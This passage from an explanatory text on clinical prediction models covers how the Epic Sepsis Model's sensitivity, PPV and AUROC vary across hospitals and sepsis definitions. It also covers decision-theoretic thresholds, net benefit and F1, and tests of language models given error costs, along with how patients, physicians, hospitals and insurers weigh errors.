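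The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because these scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. The number of such patients depends on how fast a hospital draws and processes blood, so the same model can be more useful at one hospital than at another.

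### Copying another hospital's threshold

The score needed for 60% sensitivity is the score that 60% of septic patients reached before sepsis began. That score was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss the roughly 40% of septic patients who never reached 14 in time, as well as those whose scores peaked between 14 and 36. Emory would catch more than 60% of its septic patients with Michigan's threshold, but it would also flag more patients who don't have sepsis.

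The starting threshold Epic suggested also performs differently across hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would catch more than 60% of septic patients at Oregon, Emory and MetroHealth, but fewer at Michigan.

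The scores differ widely between hospitals even after each has retrained the model. One reason is that the score is not a probability. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and the same score can correspond to different risks at different hospitals. Another likely reason is the kind of sepsis each hospital sees. In the table, the score needed for 60% sensitivity rises with the share of sepsis that began in the emergency department, from Michigan to Oregon, MetroHealth and Emory. Sepsis that develops after days on a ward, in someone already ill, is harder to predict, and these patients may not reach high scores. Four health systems are too few to confirm this pattern, but it is worth checking.

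A single threshold can also work differently for different patients in one hospital. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2, without retraining it, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25. The model detected sepsis in 67% of septic patients over 69 but only 35% of those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 septic patients. Sensitivity at 25 would probably be lower at a hospital with a younger population than Tufts, even if nothing else differed.

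It is harder to tell whether retraining itself improves the model than Epic's reply implies. All four systems in the larger study had retrained the model, so none could show how it performed without retraining. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 and, at a sensitivity of 62%, a PPV of 14.5%, both within the range of the four retrained models. The comparison is rough because the Tufts team selected scores slightly differently, but it gives no sign that an untuned version 2 fails badly.

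### How much depends on the label and the ward

Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis, to separate the effect of the label from that of the hospital. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine acute care hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then ran it on 198,494 later encounters without showing staff the scores. The training label was Sepsis-3, a common research definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. They also tested the model against SEP-1, the quality measure that Duke's label followed, and against the CDC's surveillance definition.

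| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Changing the definition of sepsis changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth under a single definition. An AUROC for a sepsis model therefore means little without the definition used. The definition on which the model performed best also depended on the measure. Its AUROC was highest on SEP-1, which it was not trained to predict, and its PPV was highest on Sepsis-3, the most common of the three outcomes.

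The same study helps explain why the model's performance differs between hospitals that use the same definition of sepsis. When predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours, the model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. About 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are usually easy to rank below septic ones. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

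MetroHealth and Emory had the highest AUROCs of the four systems and the shortest stays, with a median of about five hours, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 at Oregon. Much of the difference in AUROC may therefore come from case mix, as in the earlier example of a hospital that sees only higher-risk patients.

This also affects comparisons with other products, such as Duke's Sepsis Watch. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes how Valan and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch outside Duke, on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* cites that work and says that version 2 of the Epic model generally had lower overall performance than researchers have reported for Sepsis Watch.

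The comparison is uneven because the Summa test covered only emergency departments, while the figures for version 2 include wards and intensive care. The Summa test addresses a caution from Sendak and colleagues, who had studied Sepsis Watch at only one hospital.

### One patient, hundreds of predictions

All the PPVs so far count each encounter once and treat an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* also evaluated each 15-minute score separately, counting it as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. At the same thresholds, PPV fell to 2% at Michigan, Oregon and MetroHealth and 4% at Emory.

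Two hypothetical patients show how this happens. The first patient's score passes the threshold 20 hours before sepsis begins and stays above it. The second patient never develops sepsis but has a high score throughout a three-day stay.

| | Scores above the threshold | Followed by sepsis within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with sepsis | 80 | 16 |
| Patient without sepsis | 288 | 0 |
| Both | 368 | 16 |

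The same model and patients give a different PPV depending on whether it is calculated per encounter or per prediction. One of the two flagged patients has sepsis, so the PPV per encounter is 50%. Only 16 of the 368 high scores are correct, so the PPV per prediction is 4%.

The outcome is also much rarer when each score is counted separately. About 0.2% of Michigan's scores came in the four hours before sepsis, calculated from its figures using the PPV formula, whereas 4.1% of encounters included sepsis at some point. More of the high scores count as correct when the time window is longer. At Oregon, one in 60 high scores was correct with a four-hour window, one in 26 with a twelve-hour window, and one in 4 when the window covered the rest of the stay.

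Which figure a hospital should use depends on what staff do when the alert fires. If a nurse adds the patient to a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-encounter figure applies. If someone must come to the bedside and decide about antibiotics immediately, the four-hour figure is closer to what that person will experience. That figure still overstates the number of interruptions, because hospitals usually silence repeat alerts for some hours. In the four-system study, silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low.

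Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual evaluation per patient is biased as well as incomplete. Their version of this evaluation used each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay were not counted. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score from the whole stay, but their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for septic patients, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. An alert system cannot select scores this way in practice, because nobody knows in advance when sepsis will begin.

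At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUROC per prediction dropped to 0.53. They think early false alarms in patients who later became septic had silenced alerts closer to onset.

The AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts is much lower than the 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction at the other four systems, probably partly because it was calculated differently. The Tufts team calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so it never compared a new arrival with someone on their third day. Since 72% of the sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of admission, a model can raise its AUROC considerably when such comparisons are included, just by giving new arrivals higher scores. Tufts also used the untuned model. Dutta and colleagues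 found an AUROC of 0.84 per prediction with a retrained model and an eight-hour window.

### What clinicians had already recognised

An alert may fire before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis but after a doctor has begun treating it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* therefore repeated its test with an earlier cutoff. The researchers replaced the time when the patient met the definition with the time of the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and ignored all later scores.

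The AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 at Michigan and 0.90 at MetroHealth. Among septic patients whom the model flagged in time, its median lead over clinicians was 7.1 hours at Michigan, 3.4 at Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. Michigan had the longest lead despite having the lowest AUROC, so better ranking of patients does not necessarily mean earlier correct alerts. Sepsis at Michigan tended to start later in the stay, which leaves more time for a warning.

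This is an improvement on version 1, whose AUROC before treatment was no better than chance in the later Michigan study. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy for version 2 before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The restriction may also have changed which patients were compared, since the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, rose at the same time.

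None of these comparisons can show whether the model detects sepsis that clinicians never recognised. The Sepsis-3 label in the four-system study requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as not having sepsis. The same problem arose with strokes that doctors never looked for. If version 2 flagged such a septic patient, the study counted the alert as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an alert could help most.

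Errors in the label can also make the model look better than it is. The alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after version 2 replaced version 1, but this check could not detect an effect that version 1's alerts had already had. The results from Tufts and Mass General Brigham are more reassuring, because staff there never saw the scores and the AUROC per encounter was still 0.86 at Tufts and 0.89 at Mass General Brigham.

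There is little evidence on whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, Cull and colleagues (2023) found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But they identified septic patients through billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who are more alert to sepsis may also record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die in one year. If staff record 100 similar patients the next year, plus 50 mild cases of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though treatment hasn't changed.

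## How an alert threshold puts a price on errors

A hospital that sets an alert threshold also decides, knowingly or not, how many false alarms it will accept for each correct alert. Duke chose its threshold largely to suit one nurse's workload, and a hospital that keeps Epic's suggested score of 25 adopts the vendor's trade-off. Medical decision theory has a formula for calculating the threshold from a given harm and benefit. A related measure, net benefit, gives the value of a set of alerts.

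### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, published the threshold formula in 1975 and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. Each of the four possible results has a utility, a number for how good the result is. (Whose harms and benefits the numbers include is a separate choice.)

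| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The expected utility of each option is the average of its two results, weighted by their probabilities:

- treating: *p* × U1 + (1 − *p*) × U2
- not treating: *p* × U3 + (1 − *p*) × U4

Let the benefit be U1 − U3, which is what treatment gains for a patient with the disease. Let the harm be U4 − U2, which is what treatment costs a patient without it. Treating is the better option when *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × harm. The two are equal at the threshold, which gives

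*p*\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute units. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the risk is above 10%. Conversely, any threshold *p*\* implies a benefit-to-harm ratio of (1 − *p*\*) / *p*\*.

| Threshold | False alarms that one correct alert is worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
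| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The clinicians who gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced ovarian surgery therefore differed by a factor of more than ten in how many unnecessary operations they would accept to operate on one woman with cancer. That number is 19 at a 5% threshold and 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

The benefit is the improvement that treatment brings, which can be much smaller than the damage the disease does. If no treatment helps against a cancer, the benefit of treating it is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%, however severe the cancer is.

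An alert often leads to a test before any treatment, and the 1980 paper covers this case with two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result. If *t* is the harm of the test itself, comparing expected utilities as before gives

- lower threshold: ((1 − specificity) × harm + *t*) / ((1 − specificity) × harm + sensitivity × benefit)
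- upper threshold: (specificity × harm − *t*) / (specificity × harm + (1 − sensitivity) × benefit)

Suppose treating a patient who has the disease has a benefit of 9, treating one who doesn't has a harm of 1, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a harm of 0.05. A doctor would then test when the probability of disease is between about 2% and 47%, and treat without testing above that range. If no test were available, the doctor would treat at 10%. A hospital that uses an alert to prompt a blood test can therefore justify a much lower threshold than one that uses the alert to start antibiotics.

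The formula can give the wrong threshold when the label is an outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as death. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the outcome then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of deaths, and its side effects are as bad as a 1% risk of dying. A doctor who enters a whole life saved as the benefit gets a threshold of about 1%. But for a patient with a 1% risk of death, the drug reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the harm. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk without it is above 5%.

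### What a set of alerts is worth

Compared with acting on nobody, acting on a set of alerts gains the benefit once for each true positive (TP) and loses the harm once for each false positive (FP). The total is TP × benefit − FP × harm. Dividing by the benefit and by the number of patients, *n*, and replacing harm / benefit with *p* / (1 − *p*), gives

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

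Here *p* is the threshold that matches the user's view of harm and benefit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced this measure in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit across a range of *p*. Net benefit is expressed in true positives per patient, so a value of 0.05 is equivalent to 50 correct alerts per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

Take an alert system that produces 60 true and 150 false alerts per 1,000 patients. Its value depends on who is judging it:

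- at *p* = 10%, net benefit is 0.060 − 0.150 × 0.111 = +0.043
- at *p* = 30%, net benefit is 0.060 − 0.150 × 0.429 = −0.004

This system benefits a user who accepts nine false alarms for each correct alert, but a user who accepts only 2.3 would do slightly better without it, even though the alerts are the same.

Acting on the alerts changes from a gain to a loss at *p* = 29%, the system's PPV (60 of 210). The same rule holds for any fixed set of alerts, since acting on them beats acting on nobody only if PPV is above *p*. The useful range also has a lower limit. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome, the system misses 40 of the 790 patients it does not flag, or 5%. A user with a threshold below 5% would do better to act on everyone. The alerts are therefore useful only to people whose thresholds lie between about 5% and 29%.

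At the University of Michigan, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had a PPV of 12%, so its alerts had a positive net benefit only for users who would accept more than about seven false alarms for each correct one. Seven is too low, because the net benefit calculation assumes that every true positive brings the full benefit, and most of the septic patients the model caught were already on antibiotics. If only alerts for the other septic patients count as correct, users would have to accept about 37 unhelpful alerts for each correct one.

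Net benefit can also help a hospital choose where to set the threshold. The invented model with four risk levels gives these results on its 1,000 patients:

| Patients flagged | True alerts | False alarms | Net benefit at *p* = 2% | At *p* = 10% | At *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.059 | 0.056 | **0.043** |
| Risk of 20% or more | 80 | 120 | 0.078 | **0.067** | 0.029 |
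| Risk of 5% or more | 95 | 405 | **0.087** | 0.050 | −0.079 |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.082 | 0.000 | −0.286 |

In each column, the best choice (in bold) is to flag the patients whose predicted risk is above *p*. This works because the model is calibrated. If the hospital divided every risk by 100, as in the earlier example, net benefit would be zero at all three values of *p*.

### A heart failure system with its own cost table

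Some developers state error costs and then choose the threshold by a method that ignores them. Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, describe a system meant to help clinicians decide which heart failure patients could have home care instead of returning to hospital when their health worsens. They used data on 30,021 of the 34,139 adults first diagnosed with heart failure at hospitals in the Swedish region of Västra Götaland between 2017 and 2023, excluding patients with missing information and those who died during that first hospital stay.

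The label is death from any cause within a year of discharge, and 22% of the patients died in that time. The chosen model, built from many small decision trees, was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.804 on 6,005 held-out patients, compared with 0.786 for logistic regression. The system classes patients with a predicted risk above 0.25 as likely to die within the year and therefore as candidates for home care. As in the palliative care models, death is a proxy, in this case for the chance that a patient would be better off at home.

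Clinicians on the project agreed on two scores for each result, one for the patient's quality of life and one for the burden on the health system. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with negative numbers for gains. Home care scored −1.0 for quality of life, because of greater comfort and fewer hospital stays, and −0.5 for the health system. If a patient received home care but survived the year, the error added penalties of 0.5 for quality of life and 0.25 for the health system, since treatment might have come late. If a patient died under standard care, the error added 1.0 to each score, for a poor end of life and avoidable hospital use.

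The table below adds the two scales together. The totals and the sums that follow are our own arithmetic.

| Result | Treatment cost | Error cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care, patient dies within a year | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Home care, patient survives | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Standard care, patient dies within a year | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard care, patient survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a patient with risk *p*, the expected costs are

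- home care: −1.5*p* − 0.75(1 − *p*) = −0.75 − 0.75*p*
- standard care: 2*p*

Home care has a negative cost at every risk from 0 to 1, and standard care never does. Home care is therefore the lower-cost choice for every patient, including one who is certain to survive the year, and a hospital using these costs would have no use for a prediction model. Home care also has the lower cost on each scale alone, so adding the two scales doesn't cause this result.

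The threshold formula gives the same answer. The benefit is the difference between the two totals for patients who die, 2 − (−1.5) = 3.5. The harm is the difference for patients who survive, −0.75 − 0 = −0.75. Because the harm is negative, even patients whom the model wrongly flags gain from home care, and *p*\* falls below zero.

Yu and colleagues offer the costs as an example and expect users to supply their own, so these calculations are not evidence that every heart failure patient should be at home. But the threshold of 0.25 is inconsistent with those costs. The system would recommend standard care for a patient with a 10% risk, at an expected cost of 0.20, although the expected cost of home care would be −0.83. For 0.25 to be the right threshold with everything else unchanged, a false positive would need an error cost of about 2.67 instead of 0.75.

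A penalty that high for an error might be closer to what clinicians believe. Yu and colleagues warn that a false positive could end hospital treatment too early, a serious risk for someone who would otherwise live for years. In the published table, the comfort of home care outweighs that risk.

The error costs alone give a threshold of 0.75 / (0.75 + 2) = 0.27, close to the one in use. This would be a reason to choose 0.25 only if home care and standard care were otherwise equally good, and according to the treatment costs in the table they are not.

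### What the F1 score weighs instead

Yu and colleagues chose 0.25 because it gave the highest F1 score, a common measure in machine learning that combines PPV and sensitivity. With FN for missed cases, the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The formula does not include harm or benefit. It weights false alarms and missed cases equally and leaves out patients whom the model correctly does not flag.

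For a calibrated model, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged patients and the number with the outcome. Flagging one more patient with risk *q* adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2*q* to the numerator, so it raises F1 only if 2*q* is greater than the current F1. The highest F1 in the Swedish study was 0.543, and half of that is 0.27, close to the best threshold of 0.25 that the researchers found on their data. The threshold calculated from the error costs alone is also 0.27, by coincidence.

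The threshold that maximises F1 therefore depends on how well the model predicts and on how common the outcome is. If a better model reached an F1 of 0.8, the threshold would rise to about 0.4, and some patients would no longer qualify for home care even though its harms and benefits had not changed. The threshold that maximises F1 is also never above 0.5, so F1 is unsuitable for treatments whose harm is greater than their benefit.

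For the 1,000 invented patients, F1 is 0.60 when the hospital flags only those with a 60% risk, 0.53 when it adds those with a 20% risk, and 0.32 when it then adds those with a 5% risk. Every user who chose by F1 would therefore pick the first option, but for a user with *p* = 2%, that option has the lowest net benefit of the four in the table.

The order of work in the Swedish project made this mismatch easy to overlook. The model and threshold are selected in the first step, and clinicians state the costs in the second. The researchers then plot the total cost at every possible threshold. With the published table, that total must be lowest at a threshold of zero, so the plot shows the mismatch. But the threshold has already been set, and the method doesn't require anyone to revise it.

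### Fixed error costs and uncertain prevalence

A developer who does use error costs to choose a threshold still has to guess how common the outcome will be at the hospitals that use the model. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, propose a score that takes both into account. The user states one ratio of error costs, which fixes *p*, and a lowest and a highest plausible prevalence. The method then works as follows:

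1. For a given prevalence, it reweights the test patients so that the outcome is as common as it would be there.
2. It corrects each predicted risk for that prevalence, with the same odds correction that lowered a risk of 30% to 7% at a second hospital.
3. It flags patients whose corrected risk is above *p* and calculates net benefit.
4. It averages the results over all prevalences between the two limits.

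The average weights prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale, because prevalence can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, about half of the weight falls on prevalences below 1 in 1,000.

Suppose *p* is 10% and the invented model might be used at hospitals where 2% to 10% of patients have the outcome. At a prevalence of 10%, net benefit is 0.067, as in the table. At 2%, the corrected risks in the top two groups are 22% and 4%, so only the top group gets an alert and net benefit is 0.007. Without the correction, both groups would get alerts and net benefit would fall to 0.001. The average over the whole range is 0.028, which a developer could compare with another model's average.

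In practice, nobody has to repeat the calculation for each prevalence. Flores and colleagues prove that the average equals a modified version of log loss, the penalty that developers often use in training. The modification is to clip the predicted risks, so that any risk outside a certain band counts as if it were at the edge of the band. Differences beyond the edge do not matter, because they would not change a decision at any prevalence in the range. (Their version of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives, which leaves the ranking of models the same.)

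A hospital that knows exactly its prevalence and the harm from each type of error only needs a model that places patients on the correct side of one threshold. If the prevalence is uncertain, the model has to be calibrated across the full range of thresholds that could apply.

Flores and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AUROC. They show that a calibrated model's AUROC is equivalent to its accuracy averaged over a range of prevalences, which the model's own scores determine. AUROC therefore averages the accuracy of two models over different hypothetical populations that nobody chose, even when both models are tested on the same patients. In a small public set of US intensive care records, the AUROC for predicting death was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions for African American patients were badly miscalibrated. The sample is too small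 to generalise from, but it illustrates why a hospital shouldn't rely on AUROC alone to compare groups.

The method relies on the odds correction, so it has the same weakness when hospitals differ in case mix or testing habits.

The method also needs a single ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error. Flores and colleagues say that it can average over uncertain harms too, but the formulas become hard to interpret and slow to compute, so they leave this for future work. In their syphilis example, they put the harm of unnecessary treatment at between a tenth and a hundredth of the harm of a missed case, which gives thresholds from 9% down to 1%. For illustration they use a thirtieth, which gives 3.2%. The invented model would flag 500 patients in 1,000 at a threshold of 3.2%, and 200 at 9%. Until someone settles the ratio, a table of net benefit at several values of *p* is more informative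 than one average.

### Language models that receive the costs in words

A newer approach is to give a large language model a description of the errors and use it to weigh them. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to explain the cost curves to clinicians. A clinician who had helped develop the method rated the explanations for 10 synthetic patients at 4.0 out of 5 for reliability but only 2.1 for accuracy, because they included speculation about the consequences for quality of life and the health system.

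Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether language models change their decisions in the right direction when a prompt states the error costs. They used four models that anyone can download, Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model read short descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset and answered in one word whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low.

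The researchers stated in the prompt how much worse one error was than the other. They used 11 ratios, from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse, and worded the statement in three ways. According to the threshold formula, the threshold should fall as missed cases become worse relative to false alarms, which should make "high" more likely and "low" less likely.

This check compared a cost ratio of 20 with a ratio of 2 for each type of error and measured how the probability of each answer changed. A combination of model and wording passed if the probabilities moved in the right direction for most patients with both types of error. Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, the larger Qwen and the larger Llama, both with the original wording, which stated the cost of a false negative as a multiple of the cost of a false positive. With the larger Llama, the probabilities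 moved correctly for 99.9% of patients when missed cases became more costly and for 78.6% when false alarms did.

Both of these models failed when the researchers reworded the statement. One version said that a missed diagnosis was a given number of times more serious than an unnecessary alert, and the larger Qwen moved towards "low" as that number rose. The smaller models failed with every wording. In most of the failures, the models' answers depended mainly on the size of the number and little on which error it described.

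Liu and colleagues could rank the women by actual diabetes outcome using the models' internal activations, with an AUROC of about 0.83, similar to conventional classifiers. They could also recover which error the prompt had described as worse, although this partly reflects the different wording of the two kinds of prompt. They conclude that the models represent both the risk of diabetes and the relative seriousness of the errors but do not reliably combine them. Their method finds associations inside the models and can't show what causes the failures.

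A language model applies a threshold even when the prompt doesn't mention costs. All four models tended to answer "high", some more than others. The larger Llama flagged 93% of the women who had the outcome and 53% of those who did not, while the smaller Qwen flagged 98% and 72%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women develop diabetes. Switching from the Llama to the Qwen would then find 15 more of them and add 133 false alarms, or about nine for each extra case. The switch is worthwhile only for a user whose threshold is about 10% or lower. A hospital could make it without knowing that it had changed its trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

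These results come from one small dataset and from models released in 2024, which are older and smaller than the leading models of 2026. The models also had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first, and Liu and colleagues plan to test reasoning models next. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test that with its own wording, since rewording alone made the two successful models fail.

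A simpler design separates estimating risk from deciding when to alert. The model estimates the risk, staff check that the estimates are calibrated on their own patients, and ordinary software compares each estimate with a threshold that people have worked out from stated harms and benefits. Rewording a prompt then doesn't change the threshold, and the people who chose it can see the trade-off they have accepted.

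## Costs to the patient, the institution and the clinician

How bad an error is depends partly on who bears it. A cost perspective is the choice of whether to count the patient's, the institution's or the clinician's losses when weighing errors. Suppose everyone involved agrees that a patient has a 10% risk of a serious condition. Treatment helps if the patient has the condition and does a little harm if not. The table gives invented values for the three perspectives.

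| Perspective | Harm of treating without the condition | Benefit of treating with the condition | Ratio | Threshold | Expected gain from treating at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 19 | 1:19 | 5% | +1 |
| Hospital | 4 | 16 | 1:4 | 20% | −2 |
| Clinician | 1 | 49 | 1:49 | 2% | +4 |

The last column is 0.1 × benefit − 0.9 × harm. The patient and the clinician would choose treatment, and the hospital would not.

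All three rows include the patient's harm of 1 and benefit of 19. The hospital also loses 3 units of bed and staff time whenever it treats anyone, which raises the harm to 4 and lowers the benefit to 16. The clinician loses an extra 30 units after missing a case, through a complaint, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Treating a patient who has the condition avoids that loss, so the benefit rises to 49.

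A better risk estimate would not settle this disagreement if it were still 10%. Liu and colleagues likewise write that similar probabilities of disease can justify opposite actions. They add that people usually consider missed cases worse than false alarms in medicine, although this depends on the perspective.

### How patients and physicians weigh strokes against bleeding

Patients and physicians can disagree even when both consider only the patient's health. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants such as warfarin lower that risk but cause bleeding, so anyone choosing the treatment must decide how many bleeds to accept to prevent one stroke.

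Suppose 100 patients each have a 3% risk of stroke over a year. A drug that halves this risk would prevent 1.5 strokes and cause 2 extra serious bleeds. A patient who considers a stroke four times as bad as a bleed should take the drug, because preventing 1.5 strokes is as good as avoiding 6 bleeds. A physician who considers the two equally bad should not prescribe it, because it causes more bleeds than it prevents strokes. The patient's threshold for treatment is a 1% risk of stroke, and the physician's is 4%.

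Research on warfarin suggests that physicians are often more cautious about the drug than their patients are. *Patients' perspectives on taking warfarin* (Dantas, Thompson and colleagues, 2004) reports that physicians were reluctant to start it despite its well-documented benefits, especially in elderly patients, who bleed more often. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that patients accept the risk of bleeding more readily than physicians do.

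In one study, researchers interviewed 21 older patients who had taken warfarin for at least six months. The interviews can show how people think about the drug, but not how many would accept it. Anyone who had refused warfarin, or stopped taking it within weeks because of a bleed, was not eligible.

Kılıckesmez, Aras and colleagues (2024) surveyed physicians and patients in Türkiye for *Physician and Patient Preferences for Oral Anticoagulation Therapy Decision Making*, using best–worst scaling. Respondents pick the most and least important features from each of several short lists, and researchers use these choices to estimate how much weight each feature carries. The patients were again people already taking an anticoagulant, and the researchers' affiliations include Pfizer, which sells one.

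What people say about a treatment in an interview or survey may differ from what they would choose when the stroke or the bleed could be their own. Prescribing records show what happened, but not why. *Patients' and physicians' perceptions and attitudes about oral anticoagulation and atrial fibrillation* (Mas Dalmau, Sant Arderiu and colleagues, 2017) notes that many patients with atrial fibrillation still do not receive anticoagulants. It describes the causes as unclear and suggests that patients' and physicians' attitudes may be part of the explanation. A missing prescription could mean that the patient declined, that the physician never offered the drug, or that the patient's risk of bleeding was unusually high.

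Preferences about one drug also do not apply directly to another. *Patients' and clinicians' perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation* (Osasu, Cooper and Mitchell, 2021) describes how patients have been moving from warfarin to newer anticoagulants that are promoted as safer. If a newer drug in the example caused one extra bleed instead of two, the physician's threshold would fall from 4% to 2%. The physician and the patient would then both choose treatment at a risk of 3%, although neither had changed their view of how bad a stroke is.

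Patients also differ in the threshold they would choose. Someone who lives alone and dreads losing independence may accept a high risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke, while someone who has already survived a severe bleed may accept very little. A physician can ask each patient about this before prescribing a long-term drug. A hospital has to set its alert threshold before it knows who will arrive, so it can only account for individual preferences later, when someone discusses the treatment with the patient.

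### How a hospital's circumstances change the weight of an error

Liu and colleagues write that when a hospital adopts decision support, a core consideration is whether the system's trade-off matches the institution's policy, even if that policy is implicit. Several ordinary features of hospital life shape such a policy.

The hospital's threshold for treatment depends on the supply of beds. In the opening example, the threshold is (1 + *c*) / 20, where *c* is the cost of the bed and staff time for each treated patient. When the ward is full, *c* might be 3, because someone else has to wait, and the threshold is 20%. When half the beds are empty, *c* might be close to zero, and the threshold falls to about 5%, the same as the patient's. An alert with a fixed threshold can match the hospital's threshold in only one of these situations.

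Staffing has a similar effect, but it changes in steps. If one nurse can answer four sepsis alerts an hour, as at Duke, a fifth alert delays the response to one of the others. Hiring a second nurse would justify a lower alert threshold, even though the harm from sepsis and the benefit of treating it would stay the same.

The same false alarm can lose or make a hospital money, depending on how the insurer pays. Suppose a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan that costs the hospital $200. If the insurer pays a fixed amount for the whole stay, as Medicare does for most hospital admissions, the hospital loses $200. If the insurer pays $500 for each scan, the hospital gains $300. The patient receives the same needless radiation either way. Under the second rule, a manager who counted only money would want the alert to fire for every patient, much as the heart failure system's cost table favoured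 home care for everyone.

Readmission penalties make some missed cases more expensive for a hospital than others. Medicare cuts payments by up to 3% to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of treatment for certain conditions. A return on day 29 counts towards the penalty but a return on day 31 does not, although the two patients may be equally ill. A hospital that chose its threshold to avoid the penalty would therefore have a financial reason to focus on patients likely to return within 30 days.

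If staff miss a septic patient, the hospital's score on the sepsis quality measure SEP-1 may fall, but only if the patient's record meets the measure's criteria. Because scores are reported publicly, missing such a patient harms the hospital more than missing an equally sick patient whose record does not meet the criteria, even though the error is no worse for the patient.

The rules for beds, payments and penalties show which errors are expensive for an institution, but only evidence from a given hospital can show that these rules changed its decisions. The Duke team's decision to align its label with SEP-1 is one documented example of such influence.

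### nH Predict and the end of a rehabilitation stay

An insurer's costs can differ from a patient's even more than a hospital's do. After leaving hospital, an older patient may need several weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility. Many older Americans have a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to traditional Medicare in which an insurer decides whether to keep paying for such a stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a tool called nH Predict for these stays. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), an article critical of insurers, the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

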